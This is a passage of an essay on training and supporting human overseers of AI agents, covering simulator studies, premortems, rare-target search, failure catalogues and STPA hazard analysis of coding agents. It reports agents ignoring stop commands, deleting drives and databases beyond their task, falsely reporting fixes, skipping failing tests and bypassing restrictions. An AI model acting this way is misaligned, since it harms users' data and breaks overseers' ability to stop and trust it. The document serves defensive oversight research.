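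Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams published one of these tests in 2013. Eighteen working Boeing 747 pilots faced three emergencies in a realistic simulator: an engine failure on take-off, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. When the emergencies came as they do in training, all 18 responded correctly, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release on the study. When the same emergencies came in ways they had not practised, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, and some did not recognise what was happening. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* reports that they also took longer to respond.

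None of these emergencies was new to the pilots. They had learned how to respond to a stall but not how to recognise one in its many forms, because in a drill they know what is coming and when. "People don't just have these recognition skills," Geven said. A course that shows overseers a trace labelled "unauthorised deletion" has the same weakness, because the trainees don't have to work out what is wrong.

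Real crews might do better than these pilots, because crews normally solve problems together, whereas the second pilot in the simulator worked for the researchers and acted only when asked. But other experiments had similar results. Landman (2017) found that pilots had more difficulty following the stall recovery procedure when the stall surprised them. Schroeder and colleagues (2014) trained every pilot until they could recover from two kinds of stall, then told them to expect something later in the flight and caused a stall before that point. Only 22 per cent applied the correct procedure.

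Recognition also seems to matter more in accidents than skill at the controls. Researchers at NASA (2015) classified 212 errors that pilots made in accidents. Fifty were failures to understand the situation, and only ten were failures to carry out a physical action properly. They also point out that even a well-drilled emergency requires decisions nobody has rehearsed. Pilots practise the first response to an engine fire, but what to do next depends on where they are, the weather and how much fuel is left. The second 737 MAX crew had a similar problem after correctly using the cutout switches.

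### Practising the same faults in varied ways

Casner advised varying the drills and sometimes surprising people. Landman and five colleagues (2018) tested this with 20 airline pilots in a simulated twin-propeller aircraft that few of them knew well.

When one engine on such an aircraft loses power, the other pulls the aircraft to one side and makes it roll. The pilot can counter this with the rudder and the control surfaces on the wings, but these need airspeed to work, and below about 80 knots they can't overcome the pull of one engine at high power. A pilot who is slowing down to land therefore has to either keep the speed up, or reduce power and descend more steeply. Adding power makes the roll worse, though it is tempting when the aircraft is too slow.

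Each pilot spent about half an hour practising 14 short runs with engine or rudder failures. Ten pilots knew beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated each run under nearly the same conditions. The other ten knew only that something would fail. After the first run of each pair, they learned what had failed. For this group, the researchers also mixed up the order of the faults and varied the wind, the timing and the side of the aircraft affected.

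Then all 20 took off from a different airport. The right engine slowly lost more than half its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Neither group had practised landing in this condition. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four landed somewhere else and four lost control in the air. If the kind of practice had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 180 experiments.

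The pilots also faced a surprise unrelated to their practice, in which the speed indicator gradually drifted too low. The varied group took an average of 118 seconds to identify the problem and the predictable group took 136, a difference that could easily be chance. With so few pilots, Landman could have missed a modest benefit. But the results give no reason to think that varied practice made people better at handling surprises in general. It helped them with a new problem that depended on a principle they had practised.

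The varied training may not have helped the pilots notice the problem sooner. In the landing test, both groups took a little over 20 seconds to name the engine failure. The varied group seems to have gained a better understanding of what the aircraft would do next. Overseers need that understanding too, but they first have to notice that something is wrong. During practice, the pilots always knew that something would fail. Overseers seldom know this, so their training should include plenty of runs in which nothing is wrong.

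The pilots took the test straight after practising, so we don't know how long the benefit lasts. Three pilots in the varied group happened to lose control of the roll during practice and may have learned from that, though the difference between the groups remained statistically significant without them. The varied group was slower to identify faults during practice, so a company that judged training by how smoothly the sessions went would have chosen the predictable version.

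For overseers, varied practice might mean seeing the same principle in many different situations. For example, an agent that lacks access to something may look for another way to get it. It might find a password in a settings file, use a colleague's account, or ask another agent to fetch it. A trainee who has seen several of these workarounds in traces from different kinds of work might recognise a new one. Going by Landman's results, this practice probably wouldn't help the trainee spot a different kind of failure, such as an analysis that uses one fly to represent the whole group.

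### Turning nurses' intuition into lessons

Varied practice requires someone who knows which principles to teach, but experts often can't say what they know. The neonatal nurses who detected infections before the blood tests did could not at first explain how. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter described in 1993 how interviewers drew out this knowledge with the critical decision method, by asking about particular babies instead of sepsis in general.

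This produced a list of concrete signs. According to Kahneman and Klein, some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and Gamblian checked the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a teaching programme for new nurses in 1991.

Experience from a neighbouring field can mislead overseers when the signs of trouble are reversed. People who have supervised junior colleagues may have learned to treat hesitation as a warning. But an agent may report a guess as confidently as a fact, so an overseer who waits for it to sound unsure could miss the problem.

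Kahneman and Klein say that the programme spread widely, but give no figures on whether the nurses who took it caught more sick babies. Such a programme also depends on whose knowledge goes into it. In her follow-on study, Militello relied on nurse managers to nominate experts in patient assessment. Reputation is a reasonable way to find experts, but it doesn't show how many diagnoses a nurse got right or missed, and a respected nurse may hold some mistaken beliefs about which signs matter.

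Companies that keep their agents' traces could check experts' cues more easily than hospitals can. Suppose an experienced overseer says that trouble often follows when an agent reads files outside its project folder. The company can count how often agents did this in runs that went badly and in runs that went well. If it happened in 80 per cent of the bad runs and 75 per cent of the good ones, the cue is hardly worth teaching.

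### ShadowBox

A list of cues doesn't teach people how to weigh them in a real case. Trainees could learn this by working alongside an expert, but experts have little time. In 2008, Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, developed a way around this to prepare firefighters for unusual events such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks.

The method later became known as ShadowBox. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes how it works. Trainees read about a realistic incident that pauses at several points. At each pause, they rank a few possible actions, goals, cues to watch or pieces of information to look for, and write down their reasons. Then they see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, including the minority view if the experts disagreed. They finish by writing down what the experts noticed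 that they had missed.

A training scenario for overseers might pause when an agent asks for access to a third folder. The trainee could grant access, refuse, ask which part of the task requires it, or stop the run and read the whole trace.

Hintze tried the method on 29 recently promoted fire officers. Fourteen saw the experts' answers and 15 worked through the same four scenarios without them. On the last scenario, the first group scored 86.9 for agreement with the experts and the second scored 73.6. Hintze did not account for the groups' starting scores.

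Klein and Borders then tested ShadowBox without an instructor to lead discussion, using scenarios about tense encounters between soldiers and civilians. Twenty-nine US Marines saw the experts' answers and 31 did not. The two groups did about equally well on the first scenario. On the fourth, Marines who had seen the answers picked the experts' first choice 59 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the others. Each scenario had only three or four decisions, so the gap is about one extra match in every two scenarios. Eight of the 29 Marines who saw the answers agreed with the experts less at the end than at the beginning.

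In a second trial, 30 young army officers used a tablet for 47 minutes on average, and their agreement rose from 48 to 58 per cent. The trial had no comparison group, and everyone took the scenarios in the same order, so the last one may have been easier. Klein and Borders reply that the first and last scenarios had produced similar scores in the Marine trial.

All three trials measured how closely trainees agreed with experts, and the Marine trial shows how much that measure depends on the choice of experts. Klein and Borders began with eight experts and dropped five whose answers didn't fit the approach being taught, which was to gain civilians' trust. Those five had little experience of working cooperatively with civilians, which was a reason to drop them, but the trainees were therefore learning to agree with three people chosen partly for their views. Klein and Borders, both affiliated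 with ShadowBox LLC, say they don't know how better agreement translates into performance on the job.

ShadowBox is therefore a promising way to spread existing knowledge within an organisation. Its value is less clear for failures that the experts haven't met either. A panel of security specialists might have agreed with OpenAI's on-call staff that the port sweep was no reason to stop the test. Scenarios built from real runs would let trainees compare their choices with what happened as well as with the experts' opinions. The scenarios should include some runs that ended harmlessly, so that trainees don't learn that stopping is always right.

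### The premortem

A premortem is an exercise for finding weaknesses in a plan before carrying it out. Klein (2007) describes the steps in *Performing a Project Premortem*. After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have recorded them all. Afterwards, the manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

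Because people are explaining a failure they imagine has already happened, they can raise doubts without seeming disloyal. Klein describes a session on software for planning military air campaigns. Someone who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

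Suppose a shop wants an agent to move 200,000 customer records from an old database to a new one over a weekend. On Thursday, the manager asks four colleagues to imagine that it is Monday, the migration has failed and customers are furious. They spend five minutes writing down why it failed, then read out their reasons.

| Colleague | Why the migration failed | What the manager changes |
|---|---|---|
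| Customer service worker | The agent treated an empty box as consent, and people who had never agreed to marketing emails received one | Block outgoing email until someone has checked 50 records with empty boxes |
| Database administrator | The new database ran out of space, and the agent deleted the old one to make room | Let the agent read the old database but not change it, and keep a backup elsewhere |
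| Accountant | The agent copied 300 customers twice and missed 300 others, so the total was still 200,000 | Compare the customer numbers in the two databases, not just the totals |
| Developer | The connection broke halfway, and the agent started again from the beginning | Rehearse on a copy and break the connection deliberately |

The accountant's reason would be particularly useful to whoever watches the run, because without it "200,000 records copied" would have sounded reassuring. But the list might still leave out the failure that occurs. For example, the new database might cut off long email addresses, so that customers who have them can no longer log in. The group is unlikely to think of this unless someone in the room knows how the login system works.

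A premortem can lengthen a team's list of possible failures without improving it. Klein's article says that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30 per cent, and cites a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. But Collins points out in *The premortem* that those researchers counted the reasons people gave and did not assess their quality. If a team goes from ten reasons to 13, the extra three may all describe things that never happen, and checking them takes time the team could have spent on something else.

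Veinott and colleagues (2010) measured confidence instead. They asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of several methods. A premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. After the students suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Nobody carried out the plan, so we can't tell whether the premortem made the students' confidence more accurate or only lowered it.

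The best evidence that premortems find failures that actually occur comes from an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins also reviews. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Each team had 45 minutes to either brainstorm or hold a premortem. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. A panel of senior academics judged the teams' lists of possible failures without knowing which method had produced them.

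The premortem teams found more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible, and suggested better changes to the plan. They were also better at naming the "black swans" that the original project team had missed, which Gallop's thesis, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, defines as unprecedented, hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic risks. These results are much stronger evidence than a longer list of risks would be, but they come from about 20 teams and a single historical case.

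A little evidence also suggests that premortems help when people carry out their plans. Teams of Army cadets on timed field exercises committed fewer fouls and showed less fixation when they had held a premortem, and they took no longer. For a task such as the database migration, a premortem might take five people half an hour. That seems worthwhile even if it often finds nothing, provided the team doesn't treat the resulting list as complete.

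### Why people miss rare things

Overseers learn what to look for from training and premortems, but people often miss even a familiar target if it rarely appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures of other objects, a task meant to resemble luggage screening. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one picture in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

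This is partly because people stop looking sooner. After hundreds of pictures without a tool, the volunteers had learned that a quick "no" was nearly always right. People also demand stronger evidence before they say "yes", which can be reasonable. When weapons are rare, most suspicious shapes are harmless, just as most of a monitor's flags are false alarms. But missing a weapon is far worse than searching a bag needlessly, so even a small chance of a weapon can justify opening the bag.

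The volunteers in the 2005 experiment had much less at stake than professionals do. Some of their misses may also have been slips, in which someone pressed "no" out of habit and noticed the tool a moment later. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that people missed far fewer rare targets in a similar task when they could correct their last answer. An approval system could easily let users correct such slips by waiting ten seconds before running a command, so that they could take back a "yes" in that time.

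Airports deal with the rarity of real weapons partly by planting test items. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. Whether the screener flags the weapon or misses it, the software then tells them it was a test. Screeners get feedback they rarely get from real bags, and supervisors can see how often each person misses a test item.

Suppose a screener checks 1,000 bags a day and one bag in 100,000 contains a real weapon. Without test items, the screener will see a weapon about once every 100 working days. If the software plants a test item in one of every hundred bags, they will see ten a day. However, Wolfe's volunteers missed 30 per cent of the tools when tools appeared at that same rate, so planting items this often doesn't eliminate the problem.

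A later experiment suggests that concentrated practice may help more. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) gave people short bursts of pictures in which targets were common, with feedback after each picture. They then missed fewer targets during long stretches when targets were rare and they got no feedback. The bursts worked largely by making people more willing to say a target was present, which tends to produce more false alarms. An overseer could begin the day with 20 old traces, half of them containing a known failure, before turning to live runs. Nobody has shown that this works for traces, which people read rather than scan for a shape.

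Planted items can also give false confidence, because the software can plant only the weapons in its library. A screener with a perfect score might still miss an unfamiliar device. The same limit applies to proposals to plant errors in agents' output. People from outside the team could partly address this by inventing some of the test items, so that at least the failures are new to the person taking the test.

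### Whether any of this works for AI agents

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained people to supervise AI agents and then tested them on failures the training had not covered. The case for using these methods with agents is inferred from studies of pilots, nurses, soldiers and people searching pictures. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe a wider gap in research on human oversight of AI, most of which either tests people on artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual.

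Two recent studies come fairly close. *Confirmation bias* (2025) includes an experiment that gave some people an intervention before they worked with an AI system that was usually, but not always, correct. It concerns how people judge what the system tells them, not whether they stop an agent before it acts. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) tests whether people learn a robot's strategy better when they see mistakes as well as correct examples. Unlike Landman's pilots, its participants take one test immediately and another after a delay. But they show what they have learned by choosing moves themselves, and a person can know the best move without noticing that a robot is about to make a bad one.

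*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggests what training should aim at, although it is not a training study. Thirty-six people oversaw coding agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed a defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found the defects much more often on some tasks than on others. Telling such people to be more careful would probably just lead them to run more of the same tests. They might gain more from practising on many different tasks, asking each time what they would expect to see if the agent's work were wrong.

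A trial of this idea could be fairly small. Only 13.6 per cent of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command. If training raised that to 30 per cent, a trial with about 100 people in each group would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. As in Landman's experiment, only some of the test failures should share a principle with those in the training. The researchers would also need to include many harmless runs and count how often people stopped them, because otherwise trainees who had learned to refuse everything would get a perfect score.

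## Failure catalogues and hazard analysis

Training passes on what instructors and colleagues already know. To learn about other failures, an organisation can read catalogues of what has gone wrong elsewhere. It can also use hazard analysis, which means studying how the parts of a system fit together to work out how they could cause harm, whether or not they ever have.

### What users complain about

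*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) presents MANDATE, a catalogue built from 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. It covers cases where an agent carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect, and excludes cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task. For example, it includes an agent that falsely reports fixing a bug, but not one that only fails to fix it.

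The researchers sorted the failures described in 120 posts, 15 from each of eight communities, into types. They then used a language model to search larger samples for types they had missed, and added six. The final list has 23 types in seven groups. When a language model applied the list to the whole collection, it found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
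|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without getting anywhere |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | The agent departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent reports an action it never took |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | The agent takes a drastic step without asking |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | The agent gives in to the user against the evidence |
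| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The agent reveals customers' names |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | The agent skips the failing tests so that the rest pass |

Two researchers checked the model's work on 95 posts. When the model reported a failure, it was right about 95 per cent of the time, but it found only about 66 per cent of the failures the researchers found. It may have missed a larger share of the failures in the full collection, because it had already reported a failure in about 70 of the 95 posts.

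Even perfect labels would cover only the failures people post about. The most common single type, at 15 per cent, is running on without progress, which is hard to overlook. Bypassing a security control accounts for only 1 per cent, but users can't report a bypass they never notice. The proportions also depend on the source. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), failures of outside tools and services make up 26 per cent of the cases from GitHub, where developers report bugs, but only 3 per cent of those from the research literature.

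### What users remember

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, first asking them to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind in the catalogue, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 types. Each person then read short scenarios illustrating five types and said whether they had experienced anything similar. At least one person had experienced each of the 23 types. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it in the first part of the survey.

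Some people may have said yes to a scenario that only roughly matched their experience, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a team should read a catalogue as well as hold a premortem, because a premortem relies on what people can think of themselves.

The users expected the most serious types of failure to be the hardest to notice. They also rated a failure as easier to notice if they had experienced it than if they merely found it plausible. These ratings are opinions rather than results from a detection test, so they don't show that experience had taught users to spot failures. Users could also report experiencing a failure only if they had noticed it. Someone whose agent had bypassed a security control without their noticing would have told the researchers that it had never happened to them.

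People who had only imagined a failure were also more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one tended to suggest rewriting their instructions or checking more of the work. Mittal and colleagues call the experienced users more pragmatic. But restricting permissions may be the better remedy for irreversible actions, since PocketOS's agent deleted the database despite written safety rules.

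### Accidents that reached the news

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched 3,754 records for incidents involving agents, using two public AI incident databases that rely heavily on press reports. They read the sources behind 950 records and kept the 695 in which a failure arose between a deployed agent and the people who used or encountered it. Two researchers sorted a random 200 of these into types, revising the definitions more than 16 times. They then coded 139 incidents independently, and their classifications agreed well.

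The researchers identified 12 types of failure in three stages: while the agent is working, after something has gone wrong, and over long use. They also checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had excluded. Twenty-three belonged in the study, which implies that the search missed about 230 incidents in total, but all 23 fit the existing types.

Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include chatbots, and in 453 of the 695 incidents a person was involved in every action the system took. The other 242 are closer to what an overseer deals with, and several involve deleted files. While Anthropic's Claude Cowork was tidying a desktop, the user couldn't see which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. An alignment director at Meta saw an OpenClaw agent deleting her emails, but it ignored the stop commands she sent from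 her phone and had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer. Google's Antigravity agent was asked to clear one project's temporary files but wiped an entire drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin.

Anyone about to let an agent delete data could use these cases to check their own safeguards, for example by trying the stop button from their phone and testing whether they can restore a deleted file. The cases are less useful for learning to recognise the early signs of a failure, because they mostly record outcomes, and a pattern library also needs cues. According to Wang and colleagues, neither database records how many steps the agent took between the last human input and the harm, or whether anyone had a chance to approve the action. Failures that people caught inside an organisation also rarely appear, so overseers can't learn what those people noticed.

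Turning a catalogue's entries into questions can make it more useful during a run. *AgentRx* (2026) does this for people diagnosing a failed run from its trace. One question is whether the agent has made a claim that appears nowhere in the evidence available up to that step. If an agent calls a folder empty before listing its contents, an overseer who checks for this could notice the problem before the agent deletes the folder.

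### When a known failure seems not to apply

People can have access to a precedent and still not use it. In 2014 a Shell chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands exploded during a restart. The operators were warming the reactors with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst pellets inside. Everyone at the plant believed this was impossible because tests had once shown no reaction, but the composition of the pellets had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

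*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) reports that the new pellets had already caused similar incidents at other Shell sites, where special conditions prevented an explosion. As with Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, the warning had come from another site. It isn't clear whether the designers at Moerdijk never saw it or thought it didn't apply. A company that replaces the model behind its agents should likewise ask which of its old safety tests are still valid.

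### How systems-theoretic process analysis works

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a form of hazard analysis called systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). It is meant to find accidents in which every part does its job, which a search for broken parts would miss. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries in Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off, as every parked car does on a ferry. The rental cars couldn't drive off at the port, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

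A small invented case can illustrate the method's four steps. A company asks an agent to move old project files from a shared drive to an archive. The agent copies each file to the archive and then deletes the original. A backup program copies the drive every night and keeps deleted files for 30 days. An overseer sees a running list of the files moved and can stop the agent.

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. Here, it is the permanent loss of work the company needs. A hazard is a condition of the system that will lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough, such as a needed file existing in only one copy. The corresponding constraint is that every needed file must always exist in at least two complete copies. As on the ferry, the system violates its constraint without anything breaking, because the backup program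 discards its copy thirty days after each move and leaves only the one in the archive.

The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. Here, the overseer instructs and stops the agent, and the agent issues copy and delete commands. The archive sends confirmations to the agent, which sends its list to the overseer. The diagram shows that the overseer has no independent evidence that any copy is complete, because the list comes from the agent.

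**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command in the diagram and considers four ways in which it could create a hazard.

| How the command could create a hazard | The agent deletes an original | The overseer stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Old files fill the drive, and the nightly backup fails | The agent goes on deleting files that have no second copy |
| Somebody gives it | The agent deletes a file whose archive copy is damaged | The agent stops copying a file whose original has already gone |
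| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes the original before the copy is complete | The agent has already deleted everything |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The agent carries on into folders it was not asked to clear | The overseer lets the agent resume before finding out what went wrong |

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analyst asks why each of these might happen. The agent might delete an original too early because the archive replies "received" when a transfer starts, not when it finishes. Or it might find an older file with the same name in the archive and treat that as the copy. The analyst also looks for sensible commands that have no effect. The overseer might press stop while the agent is working through a batch of 500 files and won't read new messages until it finishes. Or the agent might stop at once while the drive keeps carrying out the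 delete commands already in its queue.

Analysts can think of these scenarios without having seen this archive fail. But the misleading "received" repeats the problem with the control-panel light at Three Mile Island, and the ignored stop command resembles the case of the Meta director's emails. The method shows analysts where to look, but they still draw on past cases to imagine what might go wrong there.

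### Coding agents inside an AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to coding agents used inside a hypothetical AI company. They asked how staff could lose the ability to limit, check, reverse or stop what the agents do to the company's own code and systems. They modelled the company as a typical AI developer, using published safety frameworks, risk reports and laws.

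In the control structure, safety staff and a software engineer can each shut down an agent that writes code. One unsafe control action is for the safety staff to shut the agent down only after it has done harm. They may have recognised the danger at once but had to wait for approval, or the warning may have reached them late. In the modelled company, a person reviews a suspicious session about 30 minutes after it ends. That might be soon enough to undo a bad change to the code, but it would be too late to stop something like the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

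Another method examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident without anyone making a clear mistake. The researchers used it to identify a risk in code review. An agent submits its changes with an explanation, so even a careful reviewer may check whether the code matches the explanation instead of whether the code is safe. The researchers also looked for gaps in the published frameworks and found a named role with the authority to put a model into internal use before a full audit, but no named role with the authority to pause or restrict one.

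Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed any of these plausible weaknesses in practice. A real company may have someone who can pause a model but never have mentioned it in public. Different analysts would also have drawn a different diagram and found different hazards.

### Whether hazard analysis reaches what nobody has seen

A catalogue is most useful for failures that are new to an overseer or organisation but known to someone else. Hazard analysis might also help identify failures that are new to everyone. Leveson and Thomas write that in some comparisons, analysts were not told about a past accident, and only those using STPA found its cause.

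Leveson describes the best of these comparisons with HAZOP, an older method that looks for departures from normal operation, such as a pipe with no flow. A team of HAZOP experts examined part of a fertiliser plant before it opened and recommended 436 actions, but missed one of the design flaws that contributed to a later hydrogen fire there. A second team then applied STPA without knowing about the fire, using only information available before the plant opened. This team anticipated the causes with less than half as many people and in less than half the time.

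This is encouraging, but it is one incident at one plant. Leveson, who has a stake in the method, says that very few scientific comparisons exist. The flaw was new to the plant, but the analysts had more than a decade of experience with the method and may have seen something like it elsewhere.

The method also depends on an accurate diagram. Crane did not know that his token could delete a volume, so a diagram based on his own understanding would have left out the command that destroyed his data. He would have needed to check what the token could do as well as what he had created it for.

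The attack on Hugging Face shows a similar limit. Some of the scenarios in the 2026 study fit what happened, although OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test rather than doing routine coding. In one, an agent finds a way around a restriction. In another, staff have seen so many harmless warnings that they stop reacting to real ones. But the diagram has only one agent, so the table of unsafe control actions has no entry for messages between agents, even though the researchers' description of the company lists such messages as a risk that developers already recognise. An analyst with that description could have added a second agent to the diagram and asked what the two might do together.

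### More scenarios than anyone can watch for

The diagram in the 2026 study has three controllers and seven control actions. From these, Carlucci and colleagues derived 22 unsafe control actions and, with the help of a language model, about 250 loss scenarios. They found the scenarios "far too granular" and used a separate session of the same model to group them into about 30 more general ones. They did not rank the results, because they had no data on how often each problem occurs.

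An overseer can't keep 250 scenarios in mind while reading a trace, and even 30 is a lot, but most of them don't have to be watched for. In the archive example, the company could take away the agent's permission to delete and have a separate program remove each original after comparing the two copies. This would deal with the misleading "received", the older file with the same name and the stop command that arrives too late. Keeping a second copy of the archive would deal with the 30-day gap. The overseer could then concentrate on the remaining problems, such as the agent moving files that people are still using.

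Hazard analysis is probably more useful for setting limits before a run than for watching the run itself. Someone watching may learn more from a few well-chosen cases of past failures, especially if the records include the steps that came before the harm.

None of these studies tested whether a catalogue or a hazard analysis helps people on duty notice a failure sooner. The survey of 73 users asked for opinions, the incident study classified reports, and the fertiliser comparison tested analysts at their desks. A company could test this by giving some overseers a short list of cases, others a list of scenarios from a hazard analysis, and the rest neither. It could then compare how many planted failures each group caught and how many harmless runs each group stopped. Some of the planted failures should appear on neither list, because people who have just studied a list may look only for what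 is on it.

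## Tools, working rules and laws meant to help overseers

A list of known failures can narrow what people look for, and so can a finished plan. Overseers often start with one because the agent writes it before they have thought the task through themselves. Researchers studied this problem with airline pilots in the 1990s.

### When the computer plans first

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute simulated flights around storms. They randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning program. In the simplest version, pilots sketched their own route point by point, and the program calculated the time and fuel. The second version could also find the shortest route that kept turbulence and rain below limits the pilot chose. The third had the same tools but showed a recommended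 route as soon as each case began.

The program treated weather forecasts as certain, so on a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio it recommended a route between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have grown and merged. Four of the ten pilots who were shown the recommendation without having to ask chose that route, as did three of the ten who could ask for a route and one of the ten who could only sketch their own. The groups are so small that a gap at least as wide as four against one would occur about 30 per cent of the time even if the version of the program made no difference.

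The pilots' behaviour on an earlier flight is more informative. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 took the one it suggested, compared with two of the ten who sketched their own. Six of the sketchers stayed further from the storm. Sketchers had to look closely at the map to choose each point, so they could see how near the shorter route came to the bad weather, and some began to wonder whether the forecast was wrong. Most of the others glanced at a complete route on a national map and thought it looked fine. Both routes were reasonable that day, but only the sketchers had been led to think about the program's weakness.

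The pilots who accepted the bad route to San Antonio had still thought about the problem. Nine of the ten who saw an automatic recommendation worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them plotted the better western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and then accepted the computer's suggestion without examining it as critically. An overseer could likewise reject their own idea because it is slow, then approve the agent's plan by default.

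Making people do all the planning also has drawbacks. On another flight, four of the ten people who sketched their own routes flew into headwinds, which used about 3 per cent more fuel, and three of the ten had never looked at the winds. Layton and colleagues suggested that the program show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them. They warned that pilots might still fixate on the options the computer offered. They had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but admitted they had not realised this would happen on the earlier flight.

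A later article, *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997), draws on results from 27 airline dispatchers as well as 30 pilots. According to the article, an early recommendation can change how people assess the situation, as well as which solution they choose.

### When the computer criticises instead

*Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1999) evaluates the opposite arrangement, in which a person does the work and a program criticises it. The task was to identify antibodies in blood, which laboratories do before a transfusion because incompatible blood can cause a dangerous reaction. The group's conference paper, *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, reports that across four cases, medical technologists who had the critic made significantly fewer misdiagnoses than those who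 had no computer advice.

This is good evidence that criticism can help, but it doesn't show that criticising works better than proposing, because the comparison group got no advice at all. A program can also only criticise mistakes it is able to recognise, so a lower error rate across four cases doesn't show how people would do with a problem its designers had never considered. Having people do the work before the program criticises it might still help there, because they will have formed their own view even if the program has no useful criticism.

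Before reading an agent's plan for changing a database, an overseer could write down which tables should change and how to check the result. A second program could then look for flaws in that note, such as no mention of a backup. If the agent's plan includes a table that isn't in the note, the overseer has a reason to ask why, even if they have never seen that kind of failure.

### An inventory of measures

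Mitchell and colleagues call this kind of note a pre-commitment mechanism and list it among ways to support overseers. Two of the listed measures are their own new proposals. For the others, they cite earlier work but do not rate how strong it is. They call on other researchers to test such measures with AI agents.

| Measure | Support | How it might help with an unfamiliar failure |
|---|---|---|
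| Overseers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's | Earlier work; the flight-planning experiment points the same way | Gives them an expectation that the agent's work can contradict |
| Software asks a question before a risky approval, such as what the approval assumes | Earlier work | May expose an assumption nobody has checked |
| The organisation plants known errors in the agent's work | Earlier work, including the luggage-screening research | Tests attention, but only to errors that somebody thought of |
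| Overseers rotate between tasks and take enforced breaks | Earlier work | Keeps people alert and brings in someone with a fresh view |
| Overseers regularly do the task without AI | Earlier work | Preserves the knowledge needed to recognise a wrong method |
| Software tracks whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise | New proposal | Shows when scrutiny is fading, whatever the failure |
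| Software tracks whether the agent's writing style changes as overseers tire | New proposal | Might reveal that the agent is adapting to weak scrutiny |

The recorded judgement and the practice without AI look most useful for unfamiliar failures, because neither requires anyone to name the failure beforehand. A recorded judgement could backfire, since people may defend what they have written. It would be safer if they also wrote down what evidence would change their mind, another question Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking overseers.

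Rotation, breaks and planted errors don't depend on overseers noticing that they are tired, so these measures can still help as an overseer's judgement gets worse.

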